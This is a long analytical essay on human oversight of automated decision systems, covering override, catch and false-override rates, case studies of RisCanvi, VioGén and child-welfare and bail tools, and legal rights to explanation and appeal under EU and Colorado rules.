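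These results suggest that affected people may be better off without reviewers if tests show that the system rarely errs and that the reviewers catch few errors and introduce others. A nominal review slows the decision and, as with the recruiters' red candidates, can deprive people of the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. The deployer could instead spend the money on fewer, longer reviews for people who appeal, since they can supply facts that neither the software nor a hurried reviewer had.

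Green supports part of this argument, warning that requiring human oversight can make a bad algorithm seem safe and shift the blame for its errors from senior officials to front-line staff. If an agency trusts an algorithm only because staff will override it often, Green advises improving the algorithm or no longer using it. But Green doesn't recommend leaving decisions to software, and would require agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to win public approval before using them.

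Green also identifies the main weakness of relying on appeals: people have to ask for help after the harm has begun. Many don't know how to or can't afford to, and the remedy may be slow. The argument therefore works only where appeals are quick and easy, or where the deployer delays the harmful step until the appeal is over.

Defenders of human review reply that people can weigh circumstances missing from the data. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied how banks combine human judgement with automation, calls that judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. Green accepts that justice for an individual requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. Many of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw weighing such circumstances as their main contribution, although they earned less in the game than the system's choices would have earned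 them.

The experiments aren't a fair test of that reply. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals the same facts as the models, so nobody could telephone an applicant about a gap in the record. This tests how well reviewers combine a fixed set of facts, which software does well, but not whether they can find new ones. Scoring the experiments also requires a right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that in hiring, people disagree about what a fair outcome is, and their views change. A catch rate doesn't show whether a recruiter who departs from the system's ranking is making a mistake or applying a better idea of fairness.

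It makes sense to assign reviewers to cases where they know more than the system, as people did with the birds. The benefit office could send claims that mention illness, eviction or conflicting records to caseworkers who have 25 minutes and a telephone, and let tested software handle the simple ones. Only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work in advance this way. Their average result was positive but not statistically significant, so the office would have to run its own test, comparing the software alone, caseworkers alone and the two together on the same cases. Even if the software alone did best, the office could automate decisions that seriously affect claimants only where the law allows it.

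## What override rates show

Few deployers run such a test, but most can count how often staff change the software's output, so the override rate is often the only evidence of human control that assessors get. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. The catch rate is the same share calculated only for the system's wrong outputs, and the false-override rate is the share for its correct ones.

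Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which the system has got 100 wrong, and each changes 50 outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs changed | 45 | 5 |
| Correct outputs changed | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 45% | 5% |
| False-override rate | 0.6% | 5% |
| Errors left | 60 | 140 |

Without any review there would have been 100 errors. Reviewer A removed 40 and Reviewer B added 40, but a manager who saw only the override rate would think they were equally good.

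The three rates are connected:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

A log records only the override rate, and many combinations of system error and reviewer behavior can produce the same 5%. The override rate does limit the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct, because reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they change. The catch rate is therefore at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If reviewers change 5% of outputs and the system is wrong 10% of the time, they catch at most half its errors. If it is wrong 25% of the time, they catch at most a fifth. A low override rate is a bad sign when separate evidence shows that the system often errs, but it may mean very little when the system rarely errs.

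The arithmetic is valid only if changing a wrong output corrects it. A caseworker setting a benefit amount can replace one wrong figure with another, so the assessor should count an override as a catch only if the new decision is correct.

### Judgement and readiness to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse reviewing with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from *response bias*, which is how ready the reviewer is to object in general. The standard measures are:

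- sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)
- response bias: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and a positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to object. Reviewer A has a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of 1.3. Reviewer B changed 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, as would be expected from choosing outputs at random, and so has a d′ of 0 and a c of 1.6.

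Now suppose that Reviewer A's manager encourages staff to speak up, and A's c falls to 0.5 while d′ stays the same. On the theory's usual assumptions, A would catch 76 of the 100 wrong outputs and change about 40 correct ones. The override rate would more than double, to about 12%, but total errors would barely change, rising from 60 to 64. A would miss 24 of the system's errors instead of 55, and introduce about 40 new ones instead of 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of error does more harm.

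Poor sensitivity and reluctance to object also need different remedies. A reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad needs better information or training, while one who can tell but keeps quiet may need more time or protection from blame. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes a similar point about people whose attention fades during a long task. They may catch less because they have become worse at telling signals from noise or because they now need stronger evidence before they respond. Many standard tests can't separate the two because people raise too few false alarms. An office would have the same difficulty with Reviewer A, whose false-override rate is based on five cases.

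### Estimating the catch rate

A deployer can find out which outputs were wrong by planting errors, having a second person decide the same cases, or comparing the outputs with what later happened.

Planting errors gives the clearest answer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends regularly inserting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, as long as the test doesn't affect real people. The benefit office could copy old claims whose correct outcomes it now knows, change the identifying details, and attach a false fraud flag to some of them. Decisions on these copies wouldn't affect real claimants. The office also needs copies with correct flags, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. Twenty of each a month would add 40 cases to the usual 600, or about eight hours'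 work at 12 minutes each.

Seeded cases are an imperfect measure of how many errors caseworkers catch. If seeding makes errors much more common than usual, caseworkers may become more alert, and the office will overestimate their usual catch rate. Seeded cases also test only for errors visible in the file, because the claimants are invented and caseworkers can't phone them. In a real case, a phone call might uncover other errors.

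In a *blind second review*, another person decides a sample of real cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include outputs that the first reviewer accepted. Suppose the benefit office's caseworkers release 30 of the month's 600 paused payments and uphold the other 570. A second team reviews all 30 releases and a random 57 of the upheld pauses. It agrees with 24 of the releases, but would also have released 6 of the 57. Scaled up, that is about 60 wrongful pauses among the 570:

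estimated catch rate = 24 ÷ (24 + 60) = 29%

If the office had reviewed only the releases, it would have found 80% agreement and been satisfied. With only six cases out of 57, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 51%. The second team can also be wrong, and if both teams trust the same faulty tax record, neither will notice the error. The EDPS also suggests periodically testing staff without the system, which would show how good the second team's unaided decisions are likely to be.

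Waiting for outcomes, which seems the most objective method, is limited because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affects RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risks in Catalonia. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, had reoffending data only for people after their final release, which left out offences committed on leave or parole. No data could show what people who stayed in prison would have done outside.

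The response to a prediction can also change the outcome. Some Catalan prisoners whom RisCanvi rated high-risk for violence had no violent incidents. Antonio Andrés-Pueyo, who helped create RisCanvi, co-wrote the study that found this. He cautioned against simply treating those ratings as mistakes, the newspaper Ara reported in *A study warns that 80% of prisoners…* (2025). If staff watched these prisoners closely because of the ratings, the ratings may have been right and the precautions may have prevented violence.

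Even a visible outcome can be slow and hard to interpret. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, explain that RisCanvi's developers count someone as reoffending if they return to prison within five years of release. But some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence, so staff must apply complicated legal rules to each case. Using arrests would be quicker, but an arrest doesn't establish guilt, and arrest rates often differ between groups. Also, if 20 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, the score wasn't necessarily wrong about those 20. Outcomes can show whether a group's scores were too high or too low, but they seldom prove that a reviewer should have changed a particular score.

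### No overrides in 300 cases

A reviewer who sometimes overrides the system can still produce a log with no overrides, so such a log doesn't prove rubber-stamping. If a reviewer changes 1% of outputs in the long run, the chance of seeing no overrides in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero overrides in 300 cases is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true override rate as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

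Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of cases, which may be an acceptable error rate, and its reviewer catches 40% of the errors and never changes a correct output. The reviewer would still have about a 30% chance of making no overrides in 300 cases. The assessor can't conclude much from zero overrides until someone has tested the reviewer with seeded cases.

### RisCanvi and VioGén

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, break the terms of their leave, or harm themselves or others in prison. Professionals such as psychologists and social workers enter the risk factors, the software produces a rating, and about 100 validators confirm or change it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, published eleven years after the tool was introduced, quotes Jordi Camps, a justice department official, as saying that validators agree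 with the software in "95% of cases, if not more". That implies an override rate of 5% or less, but the figure is an estimate given in an interview, not a count from a log.

The audit's figures imply a ceiling on the catch rate. About 30% of the released prisoners in Dribia's data reoffended. The full version of RisCanvi had rated only 19% of those people high-risk for reoffending, along with 6% of the people who didn't reoffend. If a "high" rating counts as a prediction that someone will reoffend, and any lower rating as a prediction that they won't, the tool was wrong in about 29% of cases. Validators who changed 5% of the ratings could have corrected at most 17% of those errors (5 ÷ 29), even if every change was right. This estimate is crude because the figures cover different periods and a medium rating isn't really a prediction that someone won't reoffend. No validator could have foreseen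 all the offences, either, and Gaube and colleagues note more generally that error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are.

The 5% may also understate how much control the staff have. In focus groups, some professionals who work with RisCanvi said they sometimes enter a lower value for one risk factor to offset a higher value for another, so that the final rating matches their own view. The log records these cases as agreement, even though the staff have overruled the tool. On the other hand, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, another audit, found that professionals often don't fully understand how RisCanvi works, which would make it hard for them to know when to object.

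An override rate also leaves out everyone for whom the system produced no output, and even perfect review of its ratings would not help in those cases. Ara reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022, and 5,785 of them (79%) had no valid risk assessment at the time.

RisCanvi is still in use, but its model may soon be replaced. Dribia recommended a new one after a trial version identified 10 to 20 percentage points more of the people who went on to reoffend, with no more false alarms. In February 2025 the justice department told Ara that it planned to have a recalibrated version running that year. In June 2026 Singh and Castillo reported that RisCanvi still often lacked up-to-date training data, and presented more accurate candidate models based on 17 times as many releases. Camps's estimate predates all this, so the department would need a new count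 for any new version.

The figure is similar for VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be attacked again. Officers are trained to overrule its score where the evidence warrants it, but accept it about 95% of the time, Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in the New York Times in July 2024. The system scores 35 factors (Euronews, 2024). It has been in national use since 2007 and has assessed at least six million cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish inmates not to be automatically monitored in fear of AI Act*.

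Officers could raise VioGén's rating but not lower it, so every override gave a woman more protection, and no officer could correct a rating that was too high. Ratings that were too low are the more serious worry. A judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and The New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022. These cases show that officers left some disastrously low ratings in place. They don't show how often officers corrected ratings that were too low, because the review left out any women who survived because an officer raised their rating. The interior ministry launched a new version, VioGén 2, in early 2025 and dropped the lowest risk level, so the 95% figure describes the earlier version.

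*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight the AI Act requires is ineffective in practice. That may be true of both systems, but 95% agreement doesn't establish it, because Reviewer A also agreed with the system 95% of the time.

### Child-welfare screeners and bail judges

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something close to a seeded test. Screeners there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect, and use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

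Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. This is some of the best field evidence that reviewers can tell good outputs from bad, and an override rate alone wouldn't have revealed it. However, "wrong" here means that the score differed from what the model should have produced, so the study can't show how often screeners would notice a correctly calculated score that was misleading about the child. The county replaced the model in late 2018. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities.

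The evidence on judges is much less favourable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation but can overrule it. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed an offence or missed court if released. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detain. The paper uses what happens to those released defendants to help estimate the missing outcomes.

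They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble Reviewer B. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative events. (Whether judges overrule it differently by race is a question about unequal effects.) The paper doesn't name the city, so it is hard to find out whether the court has since changed its algorithm or rules.

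The two studies suggest that the result depends on who the reviewer is and what they know that the system doesn't, and an average override rate doesn't show either. Neither study proves that reviewers in general are good or bad.

### Breaking the rate down

Suppose the benefit office's four caseworkers each review 1,500 paused payments over ten months, along with 50 false flags and 50 correct ones that the office planted. Their combined override rate on the real cases is about 5%.

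| Caseworker | Override rate on real cases | Median time per case | False flags caught, of 50 | Correct flags changed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 15 minutes | 24 | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 8 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 11% | 9 minutes | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1% | 4 minutes | 3 | 0 |

Caseworker 3 overrides most often but rejects correct flags almost as readily as false ones, so the high override rate may not reflect independent judgment. The gap between 9 and 6 is small enough to be chance. Caseworkers 1 and 2 have the same override rate but very different catch rates, and the difference between 24 and 7 is too large to be chance. The comparison is fair only if the office assigns cases at random. A caseworker who gets all the claims that mention eviction will probably have good reason to override more.

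The assessor should also separate overrides by direction. A caseworker who sees only paused claims can release a payment but can't find a fraudulent claim that the software let through. Where reviewers can change a decision in either direction, a 5% override rate could consist entirely of changes that hurt the people affected. This may be a concern for RisCanvi, since Castillo finds that it tends to be more lenient than human experts. If validators are also stricter than the tool, most of their changes will raise a prisoner's risk level.

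Comparing override rates across score bands helps show what reviewers are reacting to. Overrides should be more common just above the threshold, where the software barely distinguishes between claims. If caseworkers release 12% of claims that score 80 to 84 and none that score above 95, the software may be very accurate at high scores, or the caseworkers may not dare to contradict them. Seeding a few errors with scores of 97 would help distinguish between these explanations.

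Time per case is most useful when read alongside the outcome. If caseworkers take a median of 50 seconds to accept an output and 20 minutes to change one, some acceptances may be easy cases, but caseworkers are probably also accepting outputs when they run short of time. The assessor can check whether the override rate drops late in the shift or when the queue is long. To find out whether caseworkers have become worse at judging or only less willing to object, the office has to plant cases at those times too. The EDPS suggests auditing a set share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering both positive and negative outcomes. If caseworkers override 5% of cases, a simple random sample of 60 would contain about three overrides, so the office should sample overrides and acceptances separately.

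### Why a target backfires

A minimum override rate, which a manager might set to prevent rubber-stamping, can lead reviewers to override correct decisions. Suppose the minimum is 5%, and Reviewer A meets it while the system is wrong in 10% of cases. The office then improves the software until it is wrong in only 2%. With the same catch rate and false-override rate, A would now change about 14 outputs in 1,000, 36 short of the target. Only 11 errors would remain among the other 986 outputs, all of which A had already missed. If A overrode 36 more outputs at random to meet the target, almost all of them would be correct decisions.

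A maximum override rate, by contrast, leaves some errors uncorrected. Caseworkers who may override no more than 2% of outputs a month will save their overrides for the most obvious errors, and they may have none left for someone whose case comes up at the end of the month.

The EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate as possible performance indicators for oversight, but warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't be in production. A rise in overrides could mean that reviewers have become more vigilant or that the software has got worse, and a target for overrides would reward staff either way. It is safer to treat a change in the override rate as a reason to look at the cases, and to judge reviewers on how they handle both seeded errors and seeded correct outputs.

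## Notice, explanation and grounds for a challenge

Reviewer A, the better reviewer in the earlier comparison, missed 55 of the system's 100 errors. The people affected may notice these errors because they know their own debts, jobs and illnesses. But to appeal effectively, they need to know that someone has made a decision about them, that a system shaped it, which facts and reasons led to it, and what they can dispute.

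People don't always know that a decision was made about them. A refused borrower usually gets a letter, but a job applicant whom software ranked 1,400th may hear nothing. A tenant whose deposit went up because of a risk score may assume that everyone pays the same. Others know about the decision but not the system behind it, so they may complain about the loan officer when the problem is a record at a credit agency.

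### Five grounds for a challenge

Suppose someone applies for an €8,000 loan from a bank with a deliberately simple system. It subtracts the applicant's debts from her annual income and refuses anyone with less than €24,000 left. This applicant earns €27,000 and her file shows debts of €6,000. That leaves €21,000, so the system refuses her. Five kinds of thing could be wrong with the refusal:

| Ground | Example | What the applicant needs to know |
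|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | €4,000 of the debt belongs to someone with the same name | The figures the bank used and who supplied each one |
| Wrong inference from correct data | The figures are right, but people like her, who pay almost no rent, usually repay | What the bank inferred, and how often that inference is right for similar people |
| Missing circumstances | She has signed a contract for a job that pays €34,000 | What the system considered, so that she can see what it left out |
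| Wrong or unlawful rule | The bank sets a higher cut-off for foreign nationals | The rule, the cut-off and how they affect other people |
| Unfair procedure | The bank promised that an employee would read her file, but nobody did | Who or what decided, when, and what they looked at |

With the right information, the applicant can often use her own papers to prove that the data was wrong or that the decision left out relevant circumstances. To prove that an inference was wrong or a rule was unlawful, she usually needs results for other people, which only the bank has and which even a clear explanation of her own case won't include.

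### What deployers must tell people

For solely automated decisions, the GDPR requires deployers to tell people about the automation and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, indicated that the customer couldn't afford it. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result, but the agency withheld the details, citing trade secrecy.

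The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

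The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on these explanations on 21 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the guidelines distinguish two kinds. A *general explanation* describes the process, the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. The deployer should give it without being asked, usually before the decision. A *specific explanation* covers one person's decision, including the data used, the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores. The deployer must provide it on request.

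For the refused loan, the general explanation would be that the bank compares income with debts, and the specific one would include the €6,000. The applicant needs that figure to spot the mistake, but she has to ask for it, and she may see no reason to if she trusts the bank's records. The draft partly deals with this by recommending a short first layer that identifies the most relevant data. It also advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear. If a deployer limits an explanation to protect trade secrets or prevent people from gaming the system, it must tell the person that it has done so and why.

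These duties don't cover decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those decisions, if a deployer bases them on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for recruitment, credit scoring or public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. The bank's subtraction rule would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover rules written entirely by people.

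Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it relies on rules in the chapter containing those duties to decide which systems are high-risk, so affected people shouldn't count on it before December 2027.

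Colorado's act requires a notice before the decision, which can be a prominent public notice, and a fuller disclosure afterwards. In the text passed by the Colorado General Assembly, the deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. California's rules require more before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the advance notice must cover the data that affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what any human reviewer does.

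Colorado's deployers can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. Unlike the EU's Court of Justice, the act doesn't require them to submit the secret to an authority first, so the person has to accept the deployer's claim that it is a trade secret or complain to the Attorney General.

### Reasons that people can dispute

Colorado's act doesn't expressly require the deployer to give its reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would have required the deployer to disclose its principal reasons, any score or inference behind them, and the data behind that score or inference. The deployer would also have had to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal and any missing information it needed. The Attorney General has since adopted final rules, so deployers should check these details against them.

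Some of the draft's sample notices would be more useful than others. One lists income, information in bank statements and school grades as the main reasons for a student's smaller scholarship, but the student can't tell which figure counted against them or what figure would have been acceptable. Another states that a home buyer's income is above a grant programme's limit of $75,000, so a buyer who earned $71,000 would know at once that something was wrong.

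Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the October revision, makes the same distinction. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer discloses that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or what it inferred.

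Businesses object to some of this detail. The October revision would have required deployers to name each source of data, including specific brokers. Crenshaw argues that categories such as "consumer reporting agencies" should be enough, because tracing every source may be impossible for a company with many suppliers. That may be a real burden, but with only a category, the loan applicant wouldn't know where to send proof that the €4,000 debt isn't hers. A lender that can't trace a debt record will also struggle to check it.

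Under the same revision, people could see their scores on request but not have them corrected, because the act's right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Someone with a risk score of 82 can correct the rental history behind it. If the history is accurate and the score is still unreasonable, they have to ask for a human review.

### An explanation that helps only next time

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. The bank could tell its refused applicant, "With €3,000 more income, you would have qualified." This is true, since €30,000 minus €6,000 leaves exactly €24,000. It is also easy to understand and doesn't reveal the whole formula. The Court of Justice suggested that this kind of information might be enough.

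The explanation tells the applicant how to qualify next time but gives her no ground to dispute this refusal, because the bank recorded her income correctly. The bank's mistake is in her debts. She owes only €2,000, which leaves her €25,000, so she already qualifies. She might spend a year working extra shifts to become eligible for a loan that the bank should already have given her.

The explanation "With €3,000 less debt, you would have qualified" is equally true, and it would have alerted her to the error immediately, because she doesn't have €3,000 of debt. The bank can choose which of the two explanations to send.

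In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish *recourse*, which helps someone change a future decision, from *contestability*, which helps someone challenge a past one. Recourse assumes that the decision was right. The most useful counterfactuals for recourse involve things people can change, such as income, while those that reveal discrimination usually involve things they can't easily change, such as race or age. One explanation will therefore seldom serve both purposes.

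A counterfactual showing that an employer's software would have offered an applicant an interview had they been white may be enough for them to demand a review for discrimination. But software that rejects a black woman might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, and accept her only if both were. Someone therefore has to check combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. With five characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 possible changes to check, including the five single ones.

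Other challenges require facts that the explanation doesn't provide. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on an employer's personality test. A counterfactual explanation, such as that a better result would have led to an interview, would help him only if he could also show that his illness caused the result and didn't affect his work. For simple data errors, Huang and Grote find counterfactuals inefficient because only some of them expose the mistake. It is easier to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

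They propose letting people ask the system a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker. The refused applicant could ask what would happen if her debts were €2,000. Without a limit, outsiders could ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or uncover private data. But with one, someone without good advice may waste their questions.

Huang and Grote cite some philosophers who think that explanations are too burdensome or that most people can't use them. One alternative is for independent institutions to check that systems are safe, as they do with medicines. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with no agency. Such checks would also have missed the error in the loan case, because the bank's rule worked as intended and only one applicant's record was wrong.

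### Evidence that should reverse a decision

A counterfactual may justify reviewing a decision without justifying a different outcome. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a version of this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a bank refuses one applicant but would approve another with almost identical figures. If the two deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be approving the second applicant.

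Freiesleben and colleagues disagree with Huang and Grote less than they seem to. Huang and Grote ask whether information is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should lead a deployer, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside discrimination, where Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful, and identify three kinds of evidence.

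The simplest ground for a challenge is proof that wrong data changed the result. If the applicant proves that she owes €2,000, the bank's own rule requires it to approve the loan.

Another ground for a challenge is disagreement between equally good models, known as *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 models in the same way, with similar accuracy, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever answer the data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This gives the bank a good reason to reconsider the refusal, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

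The third is *overruling evidence*, meaning facts about a person that the system didn't consider and that would have changed its decision. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and puts an applicant's chance at 76%. If her new job contract raises it to 88%, the contract is overruling evidence. The original prediction may still have been the best one possible from the facts in the file.

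Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such evidence should count because decisions that use more information are, on average, at least as accurate, provided that the predictions are the best possible both with and without the extra information. If accuracy is measured by counting errors, this is guaranteed only if the bank lends to everyone who is more likely than not to repay. With a stricter cut-off, more information can increase the number of errors.

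If 100 applicants each seem 85% likely to repay, a bank with an 80% cut-off lends to all of them, and about 15 default. If new evidence shows that 50 of them are 95% likely to repay and the other 50 are 75% likely, the bank refuses the second group. On average, only 2.5 borrowers then default, but the bank also refuses 37.5 people who would have repaid, so it makes 40 errors instead of 15. The bank is still better off by its own standard, since an 80% cut-off implies that one default is as bad as four wrongful refusals, but the applicants might well weigh those errors differently.

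In practice, a bank seldom has a model that can calculate the effect of a new job contract, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the contract matters. Applicants will also tend to send only evidence that helps them, and the employee has to allow for that.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to these kinds of evidence. The argument is strongest for submitting new facts, because Article 22 lets people state their point of view where its safeguards apply. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity, which a bank could measure only by training extra models.

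The bank could cover the most common grounds in a short letter:

> Our software refused your application for an €8,000 loan. No employee reviewed it. Your annual income (€27,000) minus your debts (€6,000) is €21,000, and we require at least €24,000. Your debts are a €2,000 balance on your card with us and a €4,000 loan reported by Northgate Credit Agency. If any of this is wrong, or if we should know about something else, such as a new job, you can reply within 30 days and an employee who can approve the loan will reconsider your application.

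The applicant would see the €4,000 loan immediately and know whom to contact about it. But if the bank used a higher cut-off for foreign nationals, she couldn't tell from this letter that other applicants needed less than €24,000.

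## How appeals are decided and errors corrected

The loan applicant sees the €4,000 debt in the bank's letter and replies that it isn't hers. Her appeal could fail, depending on who reads it, what evidence they accept and what question they try to answer. If it succeeds, the bank also has to decide what to do about other applicants whose files contain the same kind of mistake.

### Filing, and the wait for an answer

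She could appeal by replying to a letter. If the bank had required people to open an account, find a form and upload a scan, it would probably have received fewer appeals without making fewer mistakes. To prevent this, the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules required at least two ways to file, available at any hour, in few steps and without a new account.

Requiring people to label their request correctly can also obstruct appeals. UK law gives people separate rights to comment on an automated decision, to have a person review it and to contest it. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of the ICO's draft guidance, says that people may use all three at once. A deployer should therefore treat "This is wrong, please look again" as a full appeal, even if it arrives on the wrong form.

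The deployer then must choose whether the decision takes effect while it considers the appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone entitled to the money might have nothing to live on while waiting. Colorado's August draft would have made deployers suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible". A landlord can postpone ending a lease, but a bank that has refused a loan has nothing to suspend and can only decide the appeal quickly.

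For the benefit office, suspension would mean paying claimants during their appeals. Suppose 60 of the month's 600 paused claimants appeal, each over a €700 payment, and 40 turn out to be entitled to it. The office would pay €42,000 early, but it would have owed €28,000 of that anyway. It would risk the other €14,000, some of which it may recover. Without suspension, the 40 entitled claimants have to find their rent elsewhere while they wait, and the ICO's draft gives deployers a month to respond, plus two more for complex or multiple requests.

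### Who decides, and what they ask

Colorado's August draft called for an independent reviewer, but a new reviewer does little good if they have the same targets as the original decision-maker and read the risk score before the appeal. The deployer can reduce the score's influence by giving the reviewer the appellant's letter and documents first.

One problem with new evidence is that people may have to prove a negative. The applicant can show her own bank statements, but they don't prove that she never borrowed €4,000 from someone else. Colorado's August draft had a good solution. If the deployer got the data from a third party and has no documents to support it, the person's word is enough. The bank would have to ask Northgate, the credit agency, for the loan agreement, and delete the debt if there wasn't one.

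The other difficulty is evidence about events after the decision. If the applicant signs a new job contract a week after the refusal, the bank can treat her letter as a fresh application. The benefit office has to be more careful, because a change of circumstances entitles a claimant to money only from the date of the change, while a correction entitles them to back-payment. If the office records every appeal as a change of circumstances, it will underpay claimants whose original decisions were wrong.

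The question that the reviewer asks can settle the result. For the loan applicant, there are at least three possibilities:

- Did the software work as designed? It did, because €27,000 minus €6,000 is less than €24,000, so the refusal stands.
- Was the refusal reasonable at the time? It was, because the bank had no particular reason to doubt the agency's record, so the refusal stands again.
- What is the right decision on the correct facts? She owes €2,000, so she gets the loan.

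Colorado's August draft left the type of review largely to the reviewer, who had to work out which type could change the outcome. In the draft's example of a shopper refused a store card, the reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that the shopper's credit score is below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at other evidence. If the score was low because of someone else's debt, the shopper would lose the appeal and have to ask separately for a data correction. In another example, a tenant gets a fuller review, mainly because they knew to send proof that an investigation found them not at fault for some recorded lease violations. The reviewer has to consider that proof.

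### Reasons, remedy and the route outside

The August draft required reasons specific to the evidence. The bank would have to tell the applicant whether it accepted that the €4,000 wasn't hers, and why. Explaining again how the system compares income with debts wouldn't be enough.

A remedy can fall short even when the appeal succeeds. If the benefit office releases a payment after three weeks but leaves the claimant with a €60 late fee, the claimant is still worse off because of the office's mistake. Caseworkers can release payments but cannot refund late fees, so someone more senior would need the power to do so and know when to use it.

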